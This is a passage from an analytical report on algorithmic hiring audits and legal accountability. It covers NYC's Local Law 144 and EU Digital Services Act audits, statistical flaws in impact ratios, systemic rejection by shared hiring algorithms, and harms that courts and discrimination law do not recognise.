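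The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has since largely stopped pursuing disparate impact cases, which reduces one of the risks of publishing an audit. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Commission, defends disparate impact law in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* as one of the few existing ways to hold employers accountable for automated hiring. If fear of the Commission was keeping audits private, more should have appeared after the policy changed in 2025. Checking this would require a new count, because the one by Gerchick and colleagues ended before then. Even if the new count showed no increase, fear of litigation could still be the reason, because applicants can still sue.

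Connecticut passed a law in 2026 that requires employers, starting in October 2027, to tell people about automated hiring tools. It does not require employers to audit the tools, but courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. This gives employers a reason to test their tools and keep the results for their defence, though the public may never see those results.

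### Yearly audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union has done much better at getting companies audited. Its Digital Services Act requires a yearly independent audit of every online platform or search engine with more than 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The first reports came out in late 2024, including ones on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

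*Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system works. The system's design differs from New York's in several ways that help explain the result.

| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides which companies are covered? | In practice, each employer | The European Commission, which publishes a list |
| Who receives the audit? | Anyone who finds the summary on the employer's website | The Commission, and the public in a published version |
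| What follows a bad result? | Nothing under this law | The platform must correct the faults and report on how it did so |
| Maximum fine | $1,500 per violation per day | 6% of worldwide yearly turnover |

The public list prevents null compliance, because if Facebook published no audit, anyone could see from the list that it owed one. The Commission also has far fewer companies to watch than New York does, and those companies can easily afford auditors. The Commission has shown that it will act by opening proceedings against X in December 2023 and later against TikTok and the shopping site Temu, although not for missing audits.

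Researchers question the quality of these audits more than their number. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) compared first-round reports on how platforms protect children from targeted advertising, limit advertising based on sensitive data, and explain their recommendations. They found that auditors judged the same legal requirements inconsistently and with little technical depth.

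Much of the trouble comes from using methods developed for accountants. Firms such as KPMG, EY and Deloitte conduct the audits, and the first round followed a general standard for assurance work. An auditor inspects records, interviews managers, watches staff carry out a procedure and sometimes repeats it. This works well for a ledger, because a control that works one day will probably work the next. But a recommendation system responds to each user's behaviour, so a check at one moment gives less assurance about how the system will behave later.

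An auditor who trusts a platform's own explanations can also be badly misled. In research that Solarova and colleagues cite, TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor could confirm that TikTok displays explanations beside its videos and miss that many of them are false. Solarova and colleagues recommend testing with simulated users, the same method as the university laboratory's fictitious applicants.

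The platforms also choose and pay their auditors, which creates the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment removed. A strong mandate can therefore produce annual audits without ensuring their quality.

### Missing criteria, trade secrets and duties of care

Audits take place in Europe even though nobody has agreed how to do them, which suggests that the lack of an agreed method does not alone explain why audits are rare. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* notes that auditors must assess compliance with "a reasonable level of assurance", but the Act does not specify how much evidence that requires. It also leaves terms such as "plain and intelligible language" undefined.

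New York's auditors face similar gaps because, as Cen and Alur point out, the city's rules leave them to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* presents criteria for these audits, based partly on the law and partly on its authors' experience as auditors. Missing criteria probably explain the uneven quality of audits better than their rarity. But a company gains less from passing a test that nobody recognises, so missing criteria may still discourage voluntary audits.

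Trade secrecy is also a poor explanation for the shortage in New York, because an impact ratio requires only the applicants' groups and the tool's scores or selections. The rules even let an employer use data pooled from a vendor's other customers if it contributes its own. Employers and their auditors usually cannot see a vendor's code or training data, but this would seriously limit only a deeper investigation, such as one into why a tool disadvantages carers. Secrecy does more to prevent audits by outsiders, half of whom told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that they lacked the access they needed.

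Duties of care are rare because legislatures have seldom imposed them and courts seldom recognise one for purely economic losses. New York's experience with complaints suggests that a new duty would achieve little through private lawsuits unless people also learned that software had been used to assess them.

### Comparing mandates

Most places have few audits because no law requires them, but New York requires them and still has few. The most likely reasons there are that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them and that the city has seldom checked. Fear of lawsuits probably contributes too, especially among employers with bad results. The contrast with Europe supports this view but cannot show how much each cause matters, because the two laws differ in almost every respect. A better comparison would be between laws that differ in only one feature.

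| Suspected cause | What to change | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Employers judge their own coverage | Cover every tool that scores or ranks applicants, as Wright and colleagues suggest | More employers post audits |
| Weak enforcement | Inspect employers chosen at random | Inspected employers post more audits than the others |
| Fear of lawsuits | Let employers file audits confidentially with a regulator | More employers complete audits, particularly those with low ratios |
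| Closed access | Make vendors give auditors the data they need | Employers that had blamed missing data complete their audits |
| Missing criteria | Publish detailed criteria | More employers commission audits, and auditors also agree more often |

DCWP could begin with enforcement, since it has a larger budget and the law has not changed. It could require a random half of the city's large employers to state whether they use a hiring tool and how much weight its output carries. The answers would provide the missing data on how many employers use these tools and how heavily they rely on them. If many of the contacted employers then posted audits and the others did not, weak enforcement would explain much of why audits are rare. If most replied that their scores never outweighed other criteria, the law's definition would be the bigger obstacle.

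The causes may also work together. A broader definition might achieve nothing if employers never expected an inspection, and inspectors might achieve little if employers could decide that the law didn't cover them. If a second city adopted the broader definition and both cities inspected a random half of their employers, researchers could test whether inspections produced more audits in the second city than in New York.

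## Whether bias audits find the bias they are designed to find

Employers in New York City have published few bias audits, but enough to judge how well the method works. An auditor can follow the city's rules and still miss large differences between groups, depending on which applicants and which cutoff the auditor uses.

### Impact ratios and significance tests

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) requires auditors to calculate a selection rate for each sex and racial category that employers report to the federal government. If s is a group's selection rate and s₁ is that of the most selected group, the group's impact ratio is

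r = s / s₁

If a tool advances 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 40%/60%, or about 0.67, which fails the four-fifths rule.

A tool that advances 6 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women has the same ratio, but there the gap could easily be luck. A significance test allows for the size of the groups by calculating

z = (s₁ − s) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n)]

where n₁ and n are the numbers of applicants in the two groups and p is the selection rate for both groups together. If the tool treated the groups alike, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time. With 100 applicants in each group z is 2.83, and with ten it is 0.89. Federal guidance looks for a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant difference. New York requires only the ratio.

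### Jobs that cancel each other out

Suppose that two groups of applicants, A and B, apply for jobs in finance and warehousing through the same tool.

| Job | Group A advanced | Group B advanced | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 for B |
| Warehousing | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 for A |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule when audited separately, but pooling the jobs produces a perfect score. Pooling can also create a false alarm. Suppose one job advances 60% of applicants from each group and another advances 30%, so neither job favors a group. If 150 of 200 A applicants choose the first job, 150 of 200 B applicants choose the second, and the rest choose the other job, the pooled rates are 52.5% for A and 37.5% for B. The ratio is 0.71, which fails the four-fifths rule.

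Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, showed that pooling hides real differences. They obtained pymetrics records of about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Their agreement with pymetrics let the company ask them to remove confidential information but not veto their findings.

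Applicants to these positions play 12 or 16 computer games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The model recommends applicants who score above 0.5. The games do not reveal an applicant's race in any obvious way, and pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model.

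Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is 52.5/58.3, or about 0.90, which passes. Researchers from pymetrics had already published a similar result.

But federal guidelines apply to each job separately. Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested every position for which at least 30 applicants had given their race, using a stricter significance test because, with so many positions, some would fail by chance. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 of 772 positions (10.6%), which drew 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. Without the stricter test, the count was 136 (17.6%). They found adverse impact against Asian applicants in 5.3% of positions, which drew 14.7% of applications from Asian applicants.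 If the models had recommended both groups at the rate of the most recommended group in those positions, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

Averaging the positions' separate ratios would not have revealed the problem either, because the average for Black applicants was 0.84. Differences by sex alone were rare, with adverse impact against women in under 2% of positions. Yet Black women sent 44% of their applications to positions with adverse impact against Black women. Part of that increase comes from dividing applicants into more groups, which tends to raise the top group's rate and so lower everyone else's ratio.

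The biggest gap in the data is race, which about 60% of applicants did not report. Bommasani and colleagues expect their totals to be too low, since they could not count those applicants or test positions where too few people had answered. That is reasonable, but the percentages could be too high or too low if people who disclose their race do better or worse than those who don't. The data also come from one vendor with an unusual method, and they do not show whom employers hired. The researchers treat "not recommended" as a rejection because the average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for recruiters to read.

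### Rejection by every employer

Bommasani and colleagues could also follow one person's applications to several employers. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten.

The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If each decision were independent, the chance of four rejections in a row would be about 3% (0.418⁴), and of ten, about 0.02%. These figures are approximate because some positions are stricter than others. When the researchers used each position's own rejection rate, they still found more systemic rejection than chance would produce, whatever the number of applications.

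Some of the excess comes from how pymetrics works. It reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days and used 42 of its models for positions at more than one company. One bad performance could therefore count against an applicant at several employers for most of a year.

Another explanation is that some applicants were weaker, so careful employers acting separately would have rejected them too. The researchers had no independent measure of ability. For comparison, they analysed an earlier experiment in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections there were roughly independent of one another. But Kline's team had designed the applications to be equally appealing, so there were few weak candidates for everyone to reject. The comparison therefore does little to rule out differences in ability.

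For a simulation, researchers had pymetrics score 939 applicants with 495 models. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52 models, so nobody was a poor match for every job. But when the researchers limited the simulation to jobs that similar applicants had sought, applicants had to apply to 25 jobs to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

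Few people in the data could have experienced this. About 84% applied only once, and 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% is about 20 people. The proportion matters more if many employers in one town buy from the same vendor. Even then, a bias audit would not reveal the problem, because it compares groups and not what happens to one person. Whether such a rejection wrongs anyone is a separate question.

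### Applicants who do not give their race or sex

Suppose that a tool advances 100 of 200 applicants from group A and 42 of 100 from group B. The rates are 50% and 42%, and the ratio of 0.84 passes. Another 60 people applied without giving their group, and the tool advanced 15 of them. If 40 of the 60 belonged to B, with 8 advancing, and 20 belonged to A, with 7 advancing, the true figures are

A: (100 + 7) / (200 + 20) = 48.6%

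B: (42 + 8) / (100 + 40) = 35.7%

The ratio is now 0.73, which fails. If the 40 belonged to A and the 20 to B instead, the ratio would be 0.91. The published audit would be the same in both cases, because New York's auditors leave these applicants out of the calculation and report only how many there were.

Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the 116 New York audits they collected reported missing data on race or sex. In several, the auditors knew the race or sex of fewer than half of the applicants. The researchers calculated how far each ratio could move if everyone with missing data belonged to the group in question. In the example, B's ratio could be anywhere from 0.53, if the tool had advanced none of the 60 applicants with missing data, to 1.28, if it had advanced them all. By this method, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8.

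That is a worst case, as the researchers acknowledge, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. The share fell to 28% when they assumed these applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else. Both figures show that many passing results depend on people the auditor did not count, though neither shows that the tools were biased.

The auditor could narrow the range by publishing how many of the uncounted applicants advanced. Once readers know that 15 of the 60 did, putting all 60 in group B gives a single ratio of 0.71 instead of a range from 0.53 to 1.28. Gerchick and colleagues recommend requiring audits to report both the selection rate for these applicants and a range for each ratio.

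*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) shows that an audit's recommendations can be unstable even with complete data. Tomar trained models on US census data, hid some of the labels for race and sex, and checked whether an audit would recommend a different way of making the model fairer. The recommendation changed in 37.3% of comparisons. It changed in 53.8% when Tomar kept all the labels and reran the audit with different random choices, including which records to sample. Tomar hid the labels only from the methods for correcting the model and kept them for measuring the results, so the study does not make New York's ratios any more reliable.

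### Test data, small groups and the median

Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the New York audits, always for a racial group or a combination of race and sex. In an earlier count of 13 reports, 96% of ratios passed. The two results are compatible because each audit contains many ratios, and a single failure puts it among the 53%.

Some of the published figures are nearly meaningless. When an employer has too little data from real applicants, the rules allow test data, which 16% of reports used. One auditor generated applicants' scores at random. Random scores don't favour any group, so they reveal little about whether the hiring tool is biased. Another audit's test data gave every group the same selection rate.

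Three-quarters of the reports used real data, often without identifying whose it was. Because the rules let employers pool data, an employer's published figures may include very little about its own applicants. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of HireVue tools that appear to include results from the same analyses. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, add that the law doesn't limit the data's age or source. They suspect that the applicants in some audits were not from New York, based on the mix of groups. Both work for Eticas, which sells audits.

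Auditors may also leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. They must justify the exclusion and publish the number of applicants, according to CIO Dive. In the census figures that Galdon Clavell and González Sendino cite, eight of the 16 combinations of race and sex each fall below 2% of the city's population, including women of two or more races and Native American men. Together, these eight groups make up about 5% of residents.

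A minimum number of applicants would be a better basis for this exclusion than a minimum percentage. The exclusion is usually defended on the grounds that ratios for tiny groups are unreliable, which is true when there are 500 applicants and 2% is ten people. But 2% of a million applicants is 20,000 people, more than enough for a significance test.

Scoring by the median is a less obvious problem. Many tools score applicants and leave the employer to choose a cutoff. For these tools, the auditor finds the median score for all applicants and calculates the share of each group above it, as Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* explains. This amounts to assuming that the employer advances half of its applicants, whereas the grocery chain reads only the top quarter.

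*Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) uses two groups whose scores both average 50 but differ in spread to illustrate what can go wrong. If the scores follow bell curves with standard deviations of 6 and 14, half of each group scores above the median, so the ratio between those shares is 1. But if the employer advances only people who score above 60, it advances about 5% of the first group and 24% of the second, a ratio of about 0.20.

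Filippi and colleagues also tested the median on 77,460 real candidates, whom a recruitment company had scored from 0 to 100 with ten models. The company's actual cutoff was 50, the midpoint of the scale. In three of 20 comparisons by sex or ethnicity, the ratio was below 0.8 at that cutoff but not at the median. They propose averaging the ratio over every possible cutoff, or counting how many cutoffs pass. When an employer always uses the same cutoff, testing that one would be simpler.

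### DNA software that met its standard

*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines a detailed audit standard in forensic science. When a crime scene sample contains DNA from several people, American laboratories often use software to estimate how much more probable the sample is if a suspect contributed to it than if the suspect did not. A laboratory has to test such a program before using it in real cases, which makes the testing a first-party audit. A national standard, ASB 018, has set requirements for these tests since 2020.

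The researchers compared the standard with five public audit reports on STRmix, a leading program, from laboratories in New York City, Colorado, Maryland and Palm Beach County, Florida. When they read each requirement as generously as they could, all five audits complied. Three of the five predated the standard, so it had not required those laboratories to do anything new.

Yet the audits fell well short of the standard's main purpose, which is to establish which kinds of sample the software can handle. Federal judges have excluded results from samples outside a laboratory's tested range, but none of the four laboratories used the errors it observed to rule out any kind of sample. Maryland's laboratory found that the software wrongly linked people to a sample in up to 1.3% of tests and missed true contributors in up to 16%. It concluded that the software had performed "as expected", although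 it had not said beforehand what error rate would be too high.

Some laboratories also made the test easier than real casework. An analyst has to tell the software how many people contributed to a sample. In one New York audit, analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and those errors caused some of the software's misses. The Maryland and Palm Beach laboratories entered the correct number, which nobody would know in a real case.

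Jin and colleagues trace these gaps to the standard's wording. It requires laboratories to "address" accuracy, "consider" the effect of a wrong estimate, and carry out "sufficient" studies, but it does not define "sufficient." Maryland used one four-person mixture to test whether repeated runs gave consistent answers, while New York used eight mixtures of various sizes.

Five reports are a small sample, since 91 American laboratories use STRmix, and an official assessor might read the standard, ASB 018, more strictly. Two of the researchers also often testify as expert witnesses about such software. But a court has counted compliance with the standard in favour of admitting this kind of evidence, so a weak audit can affect a defendant. New York's bias audits have a clearer formula than ASB 018, but they also don't state when a tool fails.

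### An employment agency from search to hire

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined the whole hiring process at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, not just the software. An employer sends the agency a vacancy, and an analyst chooses search terms, searches for candidates on the commercial platform TalentClue, and draws up a shortlist. The employer then interviews and hires. The audit divided this process into seven stages and covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from September 2017 to September 2022.

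Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists were less even.

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary of €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |

The difference was also large in some industries, such as real estate and architecture, where women were 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but only 14.6% of those shortlisted. The data included nobody aged 55 or over, although that age group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The agency may have failed to reach older people, or someone may have removed them from the dataset.

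Galdón-Clavell concludes that an audit of overall results, like the audits in New York, would have passed the agency. The comparison is not quite fair, because the equal results are for hires and the unequal ones are for shortlists, and the agency does not systematically collect information on what happens after it sends a shortlist. A New York-style audit of the platform would have had the more basic problem that an auditor could not calculate a selection rate, because TalentClue's search returns the candidates who match but nobody records whom it leaves out.

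The audit cannot show who or what caused the differences. TalentClue keeps its ranking method secret, the agency has no record of analysts' search terms, and the data contain nothing about candidates' skills or experience. The candidate's gender is missing from 24% of the records. The gap in shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so the verdict would depend on the year audited. Galdón-Clavell, who founded the auditing company Eticas, recommends continuous monitoring. Auditing companies would benefit from this, but the changing results are also a good reason to do it.

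### What better rules could fix

Many of these faults come from the rules and would be fairly easy to correct.

| Fault | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Pooling hides differences between jobs | Report each position separately, as Bommasani and colleagues recommend |
| The median is not the real cutoff | Test the cutoff the employer uses |
| Auditors ignore applicants of unknown race or sex | Publish their selection rate and a range for each ratio |
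| Small groups disappear from large datasets | Set a minimum number of applicants, not a percentage |
| Test data may have nothing to do with the tool | Require auditors to run the actual tool on realistic applications |
| Data may be old or from elsewhere | Use the past 12 months of hiring relevant to New York |
| Auditors rely on data from the company under audit | Have regulators rerun a random sample of audited tools |
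| Nobody has said what counts as failure | Set the acceptable limits before the test |

Testing each position separately would also leave fewer applicants in each test. Suppose that 20 men and 20 women apply for a clerical job at the grocery chain and the tool puts six men and four women in the top quarter. The ratio is 0.67, but z is 0.73. The chain would need about eight such vacancies with the same result for the difference to be statistically significant. It could reasonably combine clerical jobs at all its stores, but a shop that hires one clerk a year could not learn much from ten years of its own records.

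A rule cannot make applicants state their race without taking away their right to keep it private. An auditor could guess from names and addresses, but wrong guesses would distort the ratios in a different way. Paired applications avoid both difficulties because the auditor invents the applicants and can send as many applications as the test requires. However, these tests cannot replace a count of real rejections.

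Even with perfect data, an impact ratio compares how often groups advance without measuring whether the right people do. A tool that picked applicants at random would pass, because its ratio would be close to 1 for every large group. The bookkeeper would then have a one-in-four chance of a recruiter reading her application, regardless of her twelve years of experience.

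## Which harms fall outside the existing categories

Even a flawless bias audit of the hiring tool would have missed how it treated the bookkeeper's career break, and a negligence claim would probably fail because she lost only a chance of a job. Cooper and colleagues distinguish injuries that courts readily recognise, such as bodily harm and property loss, from "not-yet-legally-cognizable harms", in which they include privacy violations, manipulation and discrimination by automated systems. The law does already cover some of this discrimination, since a woman can sue over a biased tool under the same statute as over a biased recruiter. Cases are harder when the victims share no protected characteristic or courts do not recognise the injury.

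### Five classes of harm

Shelby and colleagues built their taxonomy from other researchers' descriptions of harm. In 2022 they searched a database of computing research for phrases such as "algorithmic harm" and found 85 articles. Following citations and searching the publications of professional and non-profit organisations gave them another 125 sources, and they discarded 38 of the total. Two researchers recorded every kind of harm in the remaining 172, and the team merged overlapping terms until it had five classes:

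- **Representational harm** includes stereotyping, as when an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returned a disproportionate number of pictures of Black women.
- **Allocative harm** includes having fewer homes to choose from because advertisers target housing advertisements by race.
- **Quality-of-service harm** occurs when a system works worse for some groups. One study of speech recognition found an error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.
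- **Interpersonal harm** damages relations between people or takes away someone's sense of control. A woman whose former boyfriend kept turning up wherever she went discovered that a second person was connected to her car through its app.
- **Social-system harm** affects institutions, culture or the environment. Failures of automated trading, for instance, can cause sudden market crashes.

One system can do several kinds of harm at once. If an employer used that speech recognition software to score video interviews, Black applicants would have to work harder to make themselves understood, and some would still lose out on the job. About 80% of the sources described more than one kind of harm.

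The team merged 66 codes into the interpersonal class and 68 into the social-system class, compared with 10 to 14 for each of the other classes. These numbers reflect how varied the vocabulary is, not how common the harms are. Such varied vocabulary is a practical problem for auditors, who need to know what to count.

Shelby and colleagues warn that any taxonomy can divert attention from the harms it leaves out. Theirs draws mainly on academic work with a Western outlook and omits much of what campaigners have written. It also defines allocative harm as a loss to historically marginalised groups. That definition fits carers, many of whom are women, better than it fits someone rejected by a tool for using a particular web browser.

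### Groups that discrimination law does not protect

Discrimination law protects listed characteristics such as race, sex, age and disability. In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, Wachter (2022) argues that software can also disadvantage people in groups that are on no such list. Some of these groups are easy to describe, such as dog owners or video gamers. Others, such as people who move a mouse in a certain way, have no name in ordinary language. In one of Wachter's examples, which goes back to a 2013 magazine article, job applicants who used Chrome did better than those who used a default browser such as Internet Explorer or Safari.

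Safari users could sue if they showed that the rule mainly disadvantaged a protected group, such as older people. Wachter thinks such links are rare in practice. Career breaks are linked to sex, but on the vendor's hypothetical model card the link was too weak to bring the impact ratio for women below 0.8.

The European Union's highest court has been reluctant to add new protected grounds to discrimination law. In *Kaltoft* (2014) it refused to protect obesity as such, although an obese person may qualify as disabled. In *Parris* (2016) a man's partner could not get a survivor's pension because the couple had not formed a civil partnership before the man turned 60, when the law did not yet allow them to. The court refused to recognise a combined ground of age and sexual orientation. In *Coleman* (2008), however, it protected a mother whose employer had treated her badly because of her child's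 disability, and in *Bervidi* (2025) it extended this protection to parents of disabled children who are disadvantaged by neutral rules. But both cases relied on disability, which was already a protected ground.

Wachter concedes that the usual reasons for protecting a group don't fit algorithmic groups well. Safari users have no history of oppression, and a program's lower score for them doesn't reflect a belief that they are inferior. It may even be impossible to identify a group that gained at their expense.

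People whose harms fall outside the existing categories can lose the same things as victims of ordinary discrimination, including jobs, loans and control over their own plans. Wachter proposes treating a characteristic as *artificially immutable* when the way software uses it puts it beyond a person's control. Applicants may not know that a criterion exists, or may know about it but not what counts as a good result. The criterion may change as the software learns, depend on involuntary behaviour such as eye movements, or correspond to nothing people have a word for.

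On this view, disclosure is not enough. An applicant who learns that an interview tool tracks eye movements still can't do much to change how her eyes move. The browser example is weaker, because an applicant who knew about the rule could easily switch browsers.

Employers also rely on many traits that people do not choose, and Wachter accepts this when the trait's connection to the job is proven or at least intuitive, as with eyesight for pilots. In practice, the theory would therefore require employers to justify criteria that applicants cannot control. The hiring vendor would struggle to do this because it has no data on who did the job well. Employers would probably resist this requirement, since discrimination law currently includes no general "right to rational decision-making".

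### Injuries that courts do not count

A person with a legal right may still be unable to enforce it. To sue in a US federal court, she must have *standing*, which requires a concrete injury. The leading case concerns TransUnion, a credit reporting agency that wrongly labelled 8,185 people as potential terrorists or drug traffickers. According to Pierce Atwood's *Supreme Court Addresses Concrete Harm, Limits Standing in FCRA Class Action*, the agency had sent reports on only 1,853 of them to third parties.

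In June 2021, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that people can seek damages in federal court for a violation of the Fair Credit Reporting Act only if it concretely harmed them, according to SCOTUSblog's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*. The 6,332 people whose false reports TransUnion kept on file but did not send to lenders therefore could not recover damages there for its careless record-keeping, even though Congress had given them a right to sue. Impact Fund's *SCOTUS Rules on TransUnion v. Ramirez Class Action* explains that the injury must have a close analogue in history or the common law. A false credit report resembles defamation only if it is sent to someone else, such as a lender.

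The bookkeeper could probably show a concrete injury, since she lost a chance at a job. An applicant might not have standing if the tool labelled them "low commitment" but no employer saw the label, or if they got the job but never received a notice the law required. Such applicants might do better in a state court, because most states don't apply the federal standing rule.

Citron and Solove (2022), in *Privacy Harms*, accuse American courts of adding harm requirements that legislators left out. Even if a plaintiff has standing, the law may not compensate her kind of loss. In *FAA v. Cooper* (2012), a pilot sued after one federal agency told another that he had HIV. The Supreme Court held that emotional distress alone did not count as "actual damages" under the Privacy Act of 1974. Negligence law also limits claims for purely economic or emotional loss.

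Causation is also hard to prove, and secrecy makes it harder. If a company shares someone's data today and an insurer charges her more three years later, she may never be able to connect the two. Wachter explains that a claimant in a discrimination case has to link the rule she is challenging to a protected characteristic, which is hard if she cannot find out what the rule is. Software can also divide people into groups so mixed that a disadvantage to women does not show up in any of them.

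Some injuries are too small to sue over. Citron and Solove give the example of unwanted emails and advertisements, which do little harm one at a time but add up when thousands of companies send them to millions of people. *Beyond the Legal Lens* (2025) describes targeted advertising as many small violations over time, whereas tort law has traditionally dealt with acute and obvious injuries.

Suppose an interview tool misunderstands two million applicants, and each wastes time worth $5 repeating an answer. The total loss is $10 million, but nobody will hire a lawyer over $5. A class action can combine the claims, and some statutes make suing worthwhile by setting a minimum payment that requires no proof of loss. The Fair Credit Reporting Act sets that minimum at $100 for a wilful violation. At that rate the company would owe $200 million, twenty times the harm, which helps explain why companies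 fight such claims so hard. After *TransUnion*, people without a concrete injury cannot collect even the minimum in federal court.

The table shows roughly how American law and a New York-style bias audit treat different kinds of harm.

| Kind of harm | Does negligence law reach it? | Does discrimination law? | Does a standard bias audit record it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical injury | Yes | Rarely | No |
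| Job lost because of a rule that disadvantages women | Rarely, because the loss is economic | Yes, unless the employer can justify the rule | Yes, if the gap appears in the pooled figures |
| Job lost because of a career break or browser | Rarely | Only through a strong link with a protected group | No |
| Rejection by every employer | Rarely | Only if it follows protected lines | No |
| Stereotyping that costs nobody a job | Rarely | Sometimes, for example as harassment at work | No |
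| Worse service for some groups | Only if it causes injury or damage | Sometimes, if it denies people a job or service | Only if it lowers their selection rate |
| Distress or loss of privacy | In narrow circumstances | Rarely on its own | No |
| Damage to public debate or the environment | Rarely, without an identifiable victim | No | No |

### Whether systemic rejection wrongs anyone

Most of the gaps in the table concern harms that people agree are bad, but philosophers disagree about systemic rejection, in which every employer turns down the same person.

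Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, start with a single employer that interviews only people with purple shoelaces. They consider this foolish but not wrong. To complain that the rule is arbitrary, an applicant would have to claim that the employer owes her a duty to pursue its own interests efficiently, and they see no reason to think it does. (They agree that rejecting someone because of her race is wrong, but not because it is arbitrary.)

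Machine learning can easily produce arbitrary rules by accident. If the few graduates of one college in the training data happened to be bad employees, hiring software might mark down all its graduates. They could apply elsewhere if only one employer used the software, but if most employers did, they would lose access to much of the job market. Creel and Hellman argue that exclusion on this scale needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks. Their objection applies even if the software passes every standard test of fairness between groups. Having several vendors may not help, because tools trained on similar data can make the same mistakes. Creel and Hellman suggest making it illegal for one company's algorithms to dominate a sector, and adding some randomness to decisions.

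Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that sharing an algorithm does not change how many people find work. If three people apply to two employers that each hire one person, somebody is left without a job whether the employers share a ranking or not. When the rankings are random, the probability that a particular applicant is left out is also the same:

shared ranking: 2/6 = 1/3

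separate rankings: 12/36 = 1/3

An applicant rejected by one employer can still be hired by another, because the runner-up at the first can be the top remaining candidate at the second.

Hedden and Raghavan point out that applicants do not have equal claims to a job, since some would do it better. Separate algorithms may therefore give more people a chance without being fairer. Even if fairness required giving two applicants chances of 90% and 10%, a system that gave them 100% and 0% would come closer than one that gave them 50% each.

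They also doubt that a shared algorithm would exclude the same people year after year, because a good one would respond to new qualifications and recent job performance. This reply is less convincing in the bookkeeper's case, because someone without a job has no recent performance to show, and every rejection lengthens the gap that the tool penalises. An employer whose software ignored gaps could stop this from continuing.

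Even if the number of jobs is fixed, it matters whether the same people are left out repeatedly. Suppose the harm of unemployment grows with the square of its length. One person who is out of work for five years then suffers 5² = 25 units of harm, while five people who are each out of work for a year suffer 5 × 1² = 5 units in total. The formula is invented, but Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that extended unemployment harms people. Whether shared algorithms concentrate unemployment in this way is an empirical question, and Hedden and Raghavan are right that the answer is far from clear.

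Hedden and Raghavan find a different objection to shared algorithms stronger. Independent algorithms make different mistakes, so one employer may spot a good applicant whom another has underrated. In some models, employers as a group hire better people when they use separate algorithms, even if a shared one would be more accurate than any of the separate ones. Combining many algorithms into one could preserve this advantage, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether it is practical. This argument works even if the bookkeeper can't prove that anyone wronged her, because employers also lose when they all overlook a good candidate.

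### Which disparities people care about

Auditors who look beyond sex and race in hiring have far more disparities to examine than time allows. They could simply start with the largest. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether members of the public choose which disparities to examine by size.

They had AI agents play characters of different races, genders and political views, with 20 characters in each group. Each character chose between two reasonable actions in an everyday situation drawn from a US survey of how people spend their time. The researchers measured the difference between the groups most and least likely to choose an action:

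D = max(r) − min(r)

where r is the share of a group that chose it. They kept 506 situations with a statistically significant difference. In one, every non-binary character made a name tag instead of taking a printed one. The researchers deliberately searched for differences and rewrote situations that showed none, so the total does not reveal how common such bias is. When they reran 306 of the situations on two other companies' models, the groups' choices followed the same order more than 90% of the time.

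They then showed 500 American adults pairs of cases from those 306 and asked which case in each pair deserved priority for review. Across 8,010 choices, the size of the difference modestly predicted priority for political views (a correlation of 0.26), but the correlations for race (0.04) and gender (0.06) were too small to be useful. People gave more priority to decisions with high stakes and to cases in which a whole group behaved identically, which many took as a sign of stereotyping.

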